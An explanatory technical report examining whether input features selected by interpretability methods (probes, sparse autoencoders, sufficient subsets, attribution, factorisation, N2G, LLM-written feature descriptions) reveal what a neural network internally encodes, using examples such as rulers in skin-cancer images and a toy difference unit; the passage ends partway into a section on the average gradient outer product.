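# Do Input Features Show What a Neural Network Encodes?

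## The premise and the terms it uses

A neural network is a chain of calculations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many millions of them, until its outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. They do not write the rules of the calculation, and nobody can read the finished network the way one reads a program. Interpretability research tries to explain trained networks. Many of its methods pick out a few features of the input, such as a patch of pixels, some words, a column of a table or the topic of a sentence. Using these features to infer what the network represents internally relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

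### Inputs, representations and units

An *input feature* is a part or property of the input. Some input features are pieces of the raw data, like a pixel or a word. Others, like the presence of a ruler in a photograph, are available to an investigator only after a person or program has labelled them.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use a notation that fits most networks. They split the network at a layer with *m* neurons. The part up to and including that layer is a function *r* that turns an input *x* into a list of *m* activations, and the rest is a function *g* that turns this list into the output, so the whole network is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*r*(*x*)). The list *r*(*x*) is the *internal representation* of *x* at that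 layer.

A *unit* is anything in the representation that an investigator can follow through a single number. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in the list. More generally, a unit can be a direction, defined by a list *w* of *m* weights. Its value is the weighted sum of the activations, *w*·*r*(*x*). A neuron is a direction with a weight of one in a single place and zeros everywhere else. Researchers moved towards directions because single neurons are often hard to characterise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes, for example, a neuron that is active both on images of cats and on images of cars.

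A representation *encodes* an input feature if someone can work out the feature's value from *r*(*x*) alone. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the feature from the activations. A photograph's pixels already determine whether it contains a ruler, so a powerful enough probe could detect the ruler from the first layer's activations, or even from the raw image. Researchers therefore often use only linear probes, which amount to finding one direction in the activations. When they write that a layer encodes rulers, they usually mean that some weighted sum of its activations separates photographs with rulers from those without.

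A network can also encode information without using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, stresses that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

### Two things called a feature

In traditional machine learning, as Bereska and Gavves note, a feature is an attribute of the data. Interpretability researchers use the same word for something they hope to find inside the network. Bereska and Gavves define these features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. In this report, *input feature* always has the first meaning and *learned feature* the second.

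There is no settled definition of a learned feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, list three from earlier work: any function of the input, any property that a person can interpret, or anything an infinitely large network might represent with a single neuron. They prefer a looser definition, a unit of data that is useful for later computation. Some of these units represent a property of the input, such as "apple", while others belong to intermediate processing, such as "food and hunger", or concern the output, such as "reach arm". A network may not keep these in separate layers. Wattenberg and Viégas add that people often try to understand learned features in terms of input data when the features may belong to hidden computation or the output. If they are right, even a carefully compiled list of input features could describe some units poorly.

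The best-known tool for finding learned features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons if the features' directions are almost at right angles to each other and only a few features are active at once. A representation would then be a sum, *r* ≈ *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*v*ₖ, where each *v* is the direction of one feature, each *s* is its strength on the present input, and most of the strengths are zero. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that estimates these directions and strengths. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of strengths, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum towards the original activations while keeping most strengths at zero. Researchers often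 call the dictionary entries latents, since "feature" already has too many meanings, and each latent counts as a unit in the sense above. The reconstruction is imperfect. In a 2024 test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, replacing GPT-4's own activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents raised the model's prediction error to that of a model with a tenth of its training compute. Researchers also have to decide for themselves what each latent stands for, usually by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

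### Why the inference is attractive

The *selected subset* is the set of input features that a method picks out. The *premise* is the assumption that this subset indicates what the internal representation encodes. Methods that otherwise have little in common rely on it. *Attribution* scores every input feature by how much it contributed to an output or an activation, and the investigator keeps the highest-scoring features. Other methods collect a unit's *top-activating inputs*, the dataset items that activate it most, and someone then looks for what those items share.

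Describing a representation in terms of inputs is appealing because people understand photographs and sentences, whereas a list of several thousand activations means nothing to a doctor, a regulator, or even the engineer who trained the model. A description in terms of inputs is also easy to produce, since it requires only the trained model and some data to run through it. The premise also has some plausibility for systems that mainly perceive. Bereska and Gavves observe that learned features map closely to the input in these systems, and less closely in systems that reason with abstractions.

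Even in perception, much depends on which input features the method has to choose from. When Pahde and colleagues grouped pixel-level attribution maps from a skin-cancer classifier, photographs with rulers stayed scattered, but grouping by scores from inside the network brought them together. Rulers appear in different places in different photographs, so no fixed set of pixels represents a ruler.

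### Dependence, encoding and origin

Rulers in skin images are a good example for examining the premise. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of labelled artifacts in public collections of skin images, defines ruler markings as straight, high-contrast lines from a measuring tool near the lesion. These markings have no bearing on whether the lesion is cancer. But Pahde and colleagues report that rulers appear beside malignant lesions in particular in ISIC2019, a public collection used to train many research classifiers, so a network could lower its training error by treating a ruler as a sign of cancer.

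Suppose that a method examines such a classifier and returns "ruler" as the selected subset. A reader could take this to mean any of three things:

- *Dependence*: the activation of a unit, or the diagnosis, changes with the ruler. An investigator can check by pasting a ruler into a photograph, or by *masking* one, which means replacing its pixels with a neutral value such as the average colour to imitate its absence.
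- *Encoding*: the presence of a ruler is recoverable from the activations of some layer.
- *Origin*: rulers formed a pattern in the photographs from which the classifier learned, and training on that pattern produced the encoding.

People slide between these easily, and "the model has learned about rulers" covers all of them. Yet they come apart.

A network can encode a feature without depending on it. An early layer that responds to lines of any sort will carry a trace of a ruler, whatever the network is for. If later layers discard the trace, the diagnosis stays the same with or without the ruler. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) observed this with a black microscope border around the picture. The border was a *planted feature*, one that experimenters put into the data so that they know the right answer. A classifier trained without the border still encoded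 it in its early layers and then filtered it out, while one trained with the border on 40% of its melanoma images carried it through to the output. Their method detects only linear encoding, so some nonlinear trace may have survived the filtering. The first classifier is also a case of encoding without origin, since no border in its training data could have produced the trace.

A classifier can also depend on a feature it does not encode, though this sounds odder. For example, a unit might respond to any long, thin, dark line. Pasting in a ruler would raise the unit's activation and might change the diagnosis, but a hair lying across the lesion would have the same effect. If nothing else in the layer distinguishes the two, nobody could work out from its activations whether a photograph shows a ruler or a hair. The classifier would then depend on rulers but encode only lines. A report that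 the unit "detects rulers" would be wrong even if the unit responded to every ruler in the test, because it responds to hairs too.

A network's encoding of a feature and its dependence on that feature can have different origins, because most image classifiers are not trained from scratch. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studied coloured patches that appeared in about half the benign images of a skin-cancer dataset and in none of the malignant ones. The network learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. It had first been trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and Rieger and colleagues froze its early layers and trained only the last ones on skin images. Whatever the frozen layers encoded about a coloured patch must therefore have come from ImageNet. The dependence came from the skin images, where patches were linked to benign lesions.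 That link is strong enough that someone who examined only the skin dataset could mistake it for the source of both the dependence and the whole encoding.

Training can also produce an encoding that the output later stops using. An engineer who discovers the ruler problem might retrain only the final layer, on photographs without rulers. The earlier layers would still encode rulers, for the same reason as before, but the diagnosis might no longer respond to them. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a similar but modest improvement, again with coloured patches. Inserting a patch made a classifier misjudge 74.9% of the malignant images that it had previously got right. After its developers retrained the final classifier on filtered data, the figure fell to 59.9%, so most of the dependence remained. The underlying large vision-language model stayed frozen, so the improvement came entirely from how the final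 classifier used the model's representation.

A claim about origin, as defined here, includes a claim about encoding, because it is about where an encoding came from. The training data can contain a pattern that the network doesn't encode. For example, rulers may be common beside malignant lesions in the training photographs, yet the network may have learned nothing about rulers, perhaps because the lesions themselves were informative enough. Finding a pattern in the data is therefore only part of an argument about origin. The argument must also show that the pattern caused the encoding, which, strictly, requires a comparison with what the network would have encoded without the pattern.

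### Probing data and training data

The *original training data* are the examples the studied model learned from. A *probing dataset* is the collection of inputs that an investigator runs through the finished model to study it. Rane and colleagues call theirs an auditing dataset and deliberately keep it separate from the training set. In other cases, the investigator has no access to the training data and uses whatever labelled collection is available.

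A description of a unit always describes its behaviour on some dataset, and it can fail on another dataset in several ways. The simplest is that the probing dataset lacks something the unit responds to. If an investigator uses only animal pictures to study a neuron that responds to cats and cars, the top-activating inputs will all be cats, and the label "cat neuron" will look secure until someone tests the network on pictures that include cars.

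Two input features may also occur together in the probing dataset but not elsewhere. Clinicians sometimes mark the skin with blue or black ink. Suppose that staff at one hospital always lay down a ruler when they do this, and that a unit responds to the ink. Every top-activating photograph from that hospital will contain a ruler, which is easier to notice than the ink. If we therefore described the unit as a ruler detector, we would predict low activation on photographs from a second hospital, where staff use ink alone, but the unit would be highly active. Sharkey and colleagues describe a real case from 2021, in which human annotators assigned very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which dataset the top-activating sentences came from.

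Probes have the same problem, so whether a layer encodes a feature depends partly on the probing dataset. If nearly every melanoma in that dataset has a microscope border, a probe can guess the border from a layer that encodes only melanoma. Rane and colleagues tested the classifier that had never trained on images with a border. As they raised the correlation between border and melanoma in the auditing data, the linear probe's score for the border rose too, though the classifier had not changed. A high score could therefore reflect a feature's correlation with others in the probing data. Checking for this requires a dataset in which the correlated features also occur separately, or a method that accounts for them jointly, as Rane and colleagues' method does.

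The gap is even wider for claims about origin. A ruler among the top-activating inputs shows that the probing dataset contains rulers, but not whether the training data did, and a classifier pretrained on ImageNet has two sets of training data to check. An SAE adds another dataset, the one it was trained on, which also affects what an investigator can find. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

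## How methods turn input features into a description of a representation

It is easier to compare methods on a unit small enough to check by hand, because we know its correct description in advance. Suppose an input has four features, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each either 0 or 1, and a unit's activation is *h* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. The activation is 1 when the first two features differ, as in the input (1, 0, 1, 0), and 0 when they match. Since *x*₃ and *x*₄ have no effect, the correct description is "the first two features differ". How close each of the five methods below comes to this description depends on the kind of answer it can give.

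### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for the smallest parts of an input that are each enough for a model to reach the same decision. Their method works with any function *u* that turns an input into one number, and a decision means that *u*(*x*) reaches a threshold *τ*. In their experiments *u* is a network's output, such as the probability that an image shows a handwritten 4, with *τ* = 0.7. For a subset *S* of the input features, *x*ₛ is the input with the features in *S* left alone and a mask in place of all the others. The method returns a collection of subsets that do not overlap, and it aims to satisfy three criteria:

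- Each subset is sufficient: *u*(*x*ₛ) ≥ *τ*.
- Each subset is minimal: no smaller subset inside it also reaches *τ*.
- The collection is complete: once the mask covers all of its subsets, the rest of the input no longer reaches *τ*.

One input can have several sufficient subsets. One of the beer reviews tested contained three separate groups of words, any one of which was enough for the network to predict a high aroma rating.

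An input with *p* features has 2ᵖ subsets, too many to check, so Carter and colleagues use backward selection. Starting from the whole input, the procedure tries masking each remaining feature, permanently masks the one whose removal leaves *u* highest, and repeats until every feature is masked. This orders the features from least to most important for keeping *u* high. The procedure then restores features in reverse order until *u* reaches *τ*. The restored features are the first sufficient subset. The procedure masks them, repeats the search on the remaining features, and stops when those left can't bring *u* up to *τ*.

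The procedure masks every feature, even after *u* has dropped below the threshold, because *u* can recover as more features go, and stopping early could leave unnecessary features in the subset. Even the full procedure guarantees slightly less than the second criterion requires, since masking any single feature of a subset takes *u* below *τ*, but masking two at once might not.

The first pass evaluates the model *p* times to choose one feature, *p* − 1 times to choose the next, and so on, for a total of *p*(*p* + 1)/2 evaluations. For a 28 by 28 pixel digit image, that is 307,720 evaluations. Finding *k* subsets takes on the order of *p*²*k* evaluations, but a graphics processor can run all the candidates for one choice in parallel, which leaves about *pk* sequential steps.

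The function *u* does not have to be an output. To study a hidden unit, an investigator can set *u*(*x*) = *w*·*r*(*x*). A sufficient subset is then a part of the input that keeps the unit's activation at or above *τ* when everything else is masked. The threshold is harder to choose than for probabilities because activations have no natural scale. One option is a fixed share of the unit's activation on the original input. The method returns nothing if the fully masked input already reaches *τ*, so it would give no description of a unit that is active by default and switches off when it detects something.

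Carter and colleagues have good evidence that the subsets can pick out real patterns. They trained 422 networks to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and their subsets matched the known binding sequences better than those from the other methods they tried. This supports the claim that a network's output depends on the features in its subset. But the subset also depends on the network, so it isn't a record of the training data. When they trained a convolutional network and a simpler multilayer perceptron on the same digits, the two performed similarly, but a subset that was sufficient for one was typically insufficient for the other. The convolutional network relied mostly on short connected strokes, and the perceptron on pixels spread over the whole digit.

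### The choice of mask

The method assumes that masking a feature removes its information, but the network still has to receive some value for every feature. Carter and colleagues use the feature's average over the data. They also tried random values from the feature's distribution, which changed the predictions by about the same amount, and zeros, which changed them more. They consider the larger change a drawback of zeros, because a mask should carry as little information as possible.

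For the difference unit, the selected subset depends on the masking value. With a threshold of 1 and the input (1, 0, 1, 0), masking *x*₂ with zero changes nothing, because *x*₂ is already zero. Backward selection can mask *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ without changing the activation, so it returns {*x*₁}. If each feature equals 1 in half of the inputs, its average is 0.5, and masking either *x*₁ or *x*₂ with that average halves the activation. Backward selection must then keep both and returns {*x*₁, *x*₂}. Masking with ones would leave only *x*₂.

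| Mask value | *h* with only *x*₁ kept | *h* with only *x*₂ kept | *h* with both kept | Sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {*x*₁} |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | {*x*₁, *x*₂} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | {*x*₂} |

The average is the most sensible of the three here, since it at least finds both features that matter. But a feature that is always 0 or 1 never takes the value 0.5, so a trained network would have had no examples of such inputs, and its activation on them could be almost anything.

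A gradient doesn't require a mask. It measures how fast the activation changes as each feature increases slightly. For this unit and input, the gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0), so raising *x*₁ increases the activation and raising *x*₂ decreases it. For the input (0, 1, 1, 0), both signs would be reversed.

None of these answers shows that the unit detects a difference. Another unit, with the activation max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), is active only when *x*₁ is on and *x*₂ is off. On (1, 0, 1, 0), it has the same gradient as the difference unit and the same sufficient subset under every mask in the table. The two units behave differently on (0, 1, 1, 0), but an investigator who analyses only the original input has no reason to test that input.

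Whether analysing more inputs helps also depends on the mask. Carter and colleagues record the values of the selected features along with their positions, then cluster the subsets from many inputs to find general patterns. With a mask of 0.5, the difference unit would produce the patterns "*x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0" and "*x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1", and a careful reader could work out the rule from the pair. With a mask of zeros, the patterns would be "*x*₁ = 1" and "*x*₂ = 1", but a unit that is active when either feature is on would produce the same patterns. The two units differ only when both features are on, and the method never analyses those inputs for the difference unit because it is inactive on them.

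Carter and colleagues prove that their procedure finds every alternative for functions that behave like a logical "or", if the alternatives use separate features. The difference unit is an "or" between "*x*₁ without *x*₂" and "*x*₂ without *x*₁". Both alternatives use the same two features, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Attribution to a whole representation

Attribution methods also need a single number to explain. For a classifier this is usually the score of one class, but there is often no reason to prefer one of a representation's *m* activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, turn all of them into one number by comparing representations. They keep the input *x* fixed and define, for any other input *x*′,

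*c*(*x*′) = *r*(*x*)·*r*(*x*′) = *r*₁(*x*)*r*₁(*x*′) + … + *r*ₘ(*x*)*r*ₘ(*x*′).

This number is large when *x*′ strongly activates the neurons that are active on *x*. An ordinary attribution method can then score the features of *x* by their contribution to *c*. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to *x*. The baseline therefore serves the same purpose as a mask.

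The construction works for linear methods, in which a feature's score for a sum of functions is the sum of its scores for each function. A feature's score for the whole representation is then the sum of its scores for the individual neurons, each weighted by the neuron's activation on *x*, so neurons with zero activation contribute nothing. Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that if a method's ordinary scores satisfy completeness, so do its scores for the representation. In that case, the scores of all the input features add up to the squared length of *r*(*x*) minus a constant that depends on the baseline.

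A layer containing the difference unit and a second unit that copies *x*₃ shows what this leaves out. On (1, 0, 1, 0) the representation is (1, 1), so *c*(*x*′) = |*x*₁′ − *x*₂′| + *x*₃′. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the scores (1, 0, 1, 0), which add up to 2, the squared length of the representation. With a baseline of 0.5 the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Whether *x*₂ matters therefore depends on the baseline, just as it depended on the mask. The scores also mix the two units, so a reader can't tell that one responds to *x*₃ and the other to a relation between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

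Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on networks trained without labels, using digits, heart recordings and small photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. Replacing these features moved it much further than replacing random ones, and the first few caused most of the movement. The scores therefore find features the representation depends on, but the test doesn't show what the representation encodes about them.

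Scoring each unit separately, to avoid the mixing problem, can still produce attribution maps that are hard to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They chose versions whose training encourages each number, or unit, to track a separate property of the image, such as a shape's position or size. A unit might respond to the inside of one square and only to the edges of a similar one, and the maps of several units often highlighted the same region. On a dataset of simple shapes, stronger pressure to separate the properties even made the units' maps more alike. They explain that position and size are both visible in a shape's edges, so two units can encode different properties while depending on the same pixels. This is a serious problem for the premise, because even a perfect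 list of the relevant pixels would then not show which property a unit encodes.

The same paper also scores training examples, which may seem a more direct way to support claims about origin. It adapts two families of methods. Loss-based methods estimate how much the model's error on a test input would change if a given example had been missing from training. Retraining the model once for every example would take too much computation, so influence functions approximate the change from the gradients of the error on the test input and on the training example, with a correction for the curvature of the training loss. Another method adds up products of the two gradients at checkpoints saved during training. When only the encoder of an autoencoder is of interest, Crabbé and van der Schaar use only the gradients for the encoder's parameters.

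Representation-based methods need only the activations. The simplest method finds the training examples whose representations are nearest to *r*(*x*) and weights them by closeness. A variant called SimplEx finds the weighted average of training representations that best reproduces *r*(*x*) and uses the weights as scores.

Of the two families, only the loss-based methods provide evidence about origin, because they estimate the effect of removing an example. But they estimate the effect on the model's error, and an example could affect the error without being the reason the encoder encodes rulers. Nearness in the representation is weaker evidence, because a photograph the model had never seen could lie just as near. A near neighbour from the training set may therefore have had no special influence. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked whether high-scoring training examples had the same label as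 the test image, and representation-based methods usually did better. But this check favours examples that resemble the test image, so it can't show which examples shaped the encoder.

### Joint factorisation of pixels, neurons and examples

Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a whole collection of images at once, with an objective that *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) had used before. They run *N* images through a trained network and arrange the results in tables of numbers. Each table *D* has a row for every pixel and a column for every image, with a separate table for each colour channel. Each table *A* has a row for every neuron in a layer and, again, a column for every image. They then look for smaller tables *P*, *O* and *F*, with no negative entries, that minimise

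Σᵢ ‖*D*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ*F*‖² + Σⱼ ‖*A*ⱼ − *O*ⱼ*F*‖² + penalties that keep the entries small.

Each product rebuilds an image, or a layer's activations, as a sum of *d* factors. The same *F* appears in every term, so pixels and neurons have to share one set of factors. The algorithm starts with non-negative tables and updates them in turn, multiplying each entry by a ratio that is above one where the entry should grow and below one where it should shrink. This multiplication never makes an entry negative, so factors can't cancel each other out, which makes it easier to read each one as a part of the whole.

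To interpret factor *k*, an investigator reads row *k* of *F*, column *k* of *O* and column *k* of *P*. The row of *F* gives the factor's strength in each image, and the investigator can use the images where it is strongest to name the factor. The column of *O* lists the neurons that take part, and the column of *P* can be displayed as a picture. Saini and Papalexakis turn this picture into a mask by keeping the pixels above its median value, so the mask keeps about half of the image regardless of what the network does.

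They tried the method with 20 factors on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which they had trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Many factors were coherent. One grouped bees, beetles and spiders, and another grouped willows, maples, pines and oaks, although the network's training had not used the broader categories "insects" and "trees". Others were less coherent. The strongest classes in one factor were telephones, cockroaches and cups, and its closest category was "household electrical devices". The factors shared fewer neurons in deeper layers.

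These groups do reflect the representation to some extent, since the activations help to determine *F*. The pictures in *P* are much weaker evidence, because the term ‖*D* − *PF*‖² contains only the images and *F* and doesn't measure whether any neuron responds to a pixel. For example, the factor for mountains, castles and bridges had blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. Those photographs may simply look like that on average, and *P* would show the pattern even if the network ignored colour. In another experiment, Saini and Papalexakis left out the pixels and factorised only the activations of a network trained on a different dataset. They still found meaningful groups, such as trees and people.

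The difference unit illustrates this gap. If a single factor follows *h* exactly across all 16 possible inputs, its best pixel column is the average of the eight inputs on which the unit is active. *x*₁ is on in half of those eight and *x*₂ is on in the other half, while *x*₃ and *x*₄ are each on in half of them. The column is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which does not distinguish the two features that fully determine the unit from the two that have no effect on it.

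### Pruning text to the words that keep a neuron active

For a language model, the top-activating inputs are passages of text. Most words in a passage have little to do with the activation, and N2G, short for "Neuron to Graph" (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), removes them automatically. It starts with the token (a word or part of a word) on which the neuron is most active. The models process text from left to right, so later text can't affect the activation, and N2G discards it. It also removes everything before the token, then restores the preceding tokens one at a time, nearest first, until the activation is at least half its original value.

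The shortened passage may still contain irrelevant words, because the method restores an unbroken stretch of text. N2G therefore replaces each token in turn with a padding token and calculates its importance as 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ original activation). In their tests, Foote and colleagues count a token as important if masking it reduces the activation by at least three quarters. Another language model, BERT, then suggests likely substitutes for the important words, and N2G measures the neuron's activation on the resulting passages. Finally, N2G combines the results in a tree. Each path starts with a token that activates the neuron and runs backwards through the words that must come before it, with wildcards in positions where the word doesn't matter.

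The tree's great advantage over a list of words is that it predicts when a neuron will fire. Foote and colleagues took the 20 most activating passages for each neuron in a small six-layer language model, built a tree from half of them and tested it on the other half. In the first layer, the trees found 85% of the tokens on which a neuron fired, and 74% of their predicted firings were correct. In the last layer, these figures fell to 67% and 45%. They explain that neurons in later layers often respond to abstract ideas that many different words can express, and that the trees, which match exact words, sometimes generalise too far. The scores apply only to strong activations, because the test passages also come from the top 20.

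Like sufficient subsets, N2G assumes that whatever is enough to activate a unit explains it. But it finds only one sufficient context in each passage. If either of two earlier words would activate the neuron, N2G stops at the nearer one, and the other enters the tree only if it turns up in a different passage or among BERT's suggestions. A tree also cannot record that a word must be absent. If a neuron fires on "bank" unless "river" comes before it, pruning would reduce every top passage to "bank", and the tree would wrongly predict that the neuron also fires on "river bank". Describing the difference unit requires such a condition, since *x*₁ activates it only when *x*₂ is off.

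Researchers have since applied the same pruning to SAE latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that pruned passages match more of the text that activates a latent than unpruned passages do, but also more text that doesn't activate it.

### Descriptions written by a language model

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to examine. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 passages that activated neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into an open pipeline, which the research group EleutherAI distributes as a library called Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tried to improve on the pipeline in a research programme that began in autumn 2025, call it the current standard.

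The pipeline first runs a large sample of text through the model, 10 million tokens in the original experiments, and records where each latent is active. Next, it shows a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and prompts it for a short description of the latent. It then gives the description to a language model, which uses it to tell activating text from other text. In the detection test, this model judges whole excerpts. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Writing descriptions for a million latents this way cost about $200.

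The choice of excerpts shown to the describing model matters as much as the choice of mask does for sufficient subsets. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the most activating excerpts produces concise, specific descriptions that miss weaker activations. Taking excerpts evenly from each tenth of the activation range sometimes made the descriptions too broad to be meaningful. Random samples of activating text covered more kinds of examples but sometimes covered the strongest ones less well. The text sample also determines which latents get a description. In one large SAE, 15% of the latents never fired on the 10 million tokens, but only 1% stayed inactive on text closer to the SAE's training data.

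Recent work mostly mixes examples that activate a latent strongly with examples that activate it weakly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's. The test includes difficult negative examples, where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that examples are typically sampled from the whole range and that descriptions are 10 to 20 tokens long. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that the existing approach for vision models still relies on the images with the highest activation. Investigators may also cover the parts of each image where the latent is inactive, or overlay a heatmap, so that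 the describing model focuses on the region where the latent is active.

A description in words can express things that a list of features can't. If a capable model saw all eight inputs that activate the difference unit, it could correctly write "exactly one of the first two features is on", which none of the other methods can state directly. But a gap in the dataset could mislead the model, as with the "cat neuron". If the dataset had no inputs with *x*₂ on and *x*₁ off, "*x*₁ is on" would fit every activating input just as well.

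A test of the description may not catch this kind of mistake. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the median description scored 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, which the paper takes as evidence that most descriptions are faithful. But the description "*x*₁ or *x*₂ is on" for the difference unit also scores 0.75, because it correctly predicts whether the unit is active on 12 of the 16 possible inputs and is wrong only when both features are on. A description can therefore reach this score by naming the right features, even if it gets the relation between them wrong. Difficult negatives are useful because they can include the inputs on which such a description fails. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its negatives from text that activates similar latents, whereas *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*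 (2026) asks a model to choose the correct description from ten candidates, or to find the five excerpts out of ten that belong to a description.

All of this concerns what activates a unit, but a unit also affects the computation that follows it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, the two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war", which neither suggests alone. To describe the output side, they multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, or they increase the latent's activation and record which tokens become more likely. A language model then describes the resulting list of tokens.

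Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both a unit's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the unit. In the output test, another model had to decide which of three sets of generated text came from amplifying the unit. Descriptions based on activating inputs did better on the input test and generally worse on the output test, and combinations of all three methods outperformed each one alone. A description can therefore be right about what activates a unit but reveal little about how the model uses it. *ADAG* (2026) likewise uses separate prompts for the text that activates a neuron and for the continuations it contributes to.

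The newest systems also let a language model run its own experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes several hypotheses about a latent, tests and ranks them, and uses the results to propose better ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent that could write test sentences and amplify a latent, and compared it with Delphi and with human experts on 27 latents. Delphi averaged 83.8%, the agent 81.6% and the experts 67.6%. They don't conclude that the experts understood the latents less well, because the experts had tried to cover weaker activations, which are often much noisier than the top examples, and the scoring model struggled to apply their more qualified descriptions. For one latent, "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's description that also included "thus far" and "to date"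 scored 59%. The comparison is small and covers a single layer of one model, but it is a reason to be careful with these scores, since choosing descriptions by score may favor the simplest ones.

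## What theory says about when the premise holds

Theorists can prove things about the premise only on tasks where they already know which inputs matter. On some of these tasks, they have proved that networks find the relevant inputs and build internal features from them. But other results show that a correct list of the relevant inputs can omit what a representation encodes, or include inputs that the representation doesn't encode.

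### Finding a few relevant inputs

In *sparse parity*, an input has *d* features, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. With *k* = 2 the label is *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 when the two features match and −1 when they differ. This is the difference unit in another coding. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, no single feature helps predict the label, because *x*₁ = 1 occurs equally often with either label. Any group of features that lacks one of the relevant *k* is just as uninformative. With 50 features and *k* = 4, there are 230,300 possible sets of four relevant features.

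Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Early in training, the change to a first-layer weight depends mostly on how strongly its input correlates with the label. On the parity data above, all these correlations are zero, so the gradient provides very little guidance. It provides more when the relevant inputs have a nonzero average. For example, if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and each averages 0.5, each has a covariance of 0.5 − 0.5³ = 0.375 with their product, while the irrelevant features still have a covariance of zero.

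Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) prove a theorem based on this idea in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Their inputs are combinations of patterns, such as the lines and rectangles in an image, and the label depends only on how many of *k* relevant patterns are present. In the parity case, the label is whether that number is odd. They assume that every relevant pattern has the same positive correlation with the label and that the irrelevant patterns are independent of everything else. They prove that, under some conditions on *k* and on how common the irrelevant patterns are, gradient descent trains a two-layer network to any desired error with high probability. The neurons first learn rough approximations of the relevant patterns and then improve them. The network learns an accurate classifier on top of these neurons only afterwards.

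A linear model with features chosen before any data is seen would need exponentially many of them, so the network's advantage comes from learning its features. Its success also depends on how the patterns are distributed. If all patterns occur independently half of the time, no efficient statistical query algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing. This very broad class covers algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, and Shi and colleagues include the gradient descent used in practice.

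The premise holds for this family of tasks. The network depends on the relevant patterns, and its neurons represent them because of a correlation in the training data. But the network has only two layers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the hierarchical representations often seen in practice. Their proof also doesn't provide a way to identify the relevant patterns in a network that someone else has trained.

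### The average gradient outer product

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a way to do this. For a network *f* with one output and *n* inputs, they calculate the *average gradient outer product*,

*G* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ.

*G* summarises what the output depends on. It is a table with a row and a column for every input feature. Each diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one feature. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the sensitivities to two features, which tends to be positive when they usually have the same sign.

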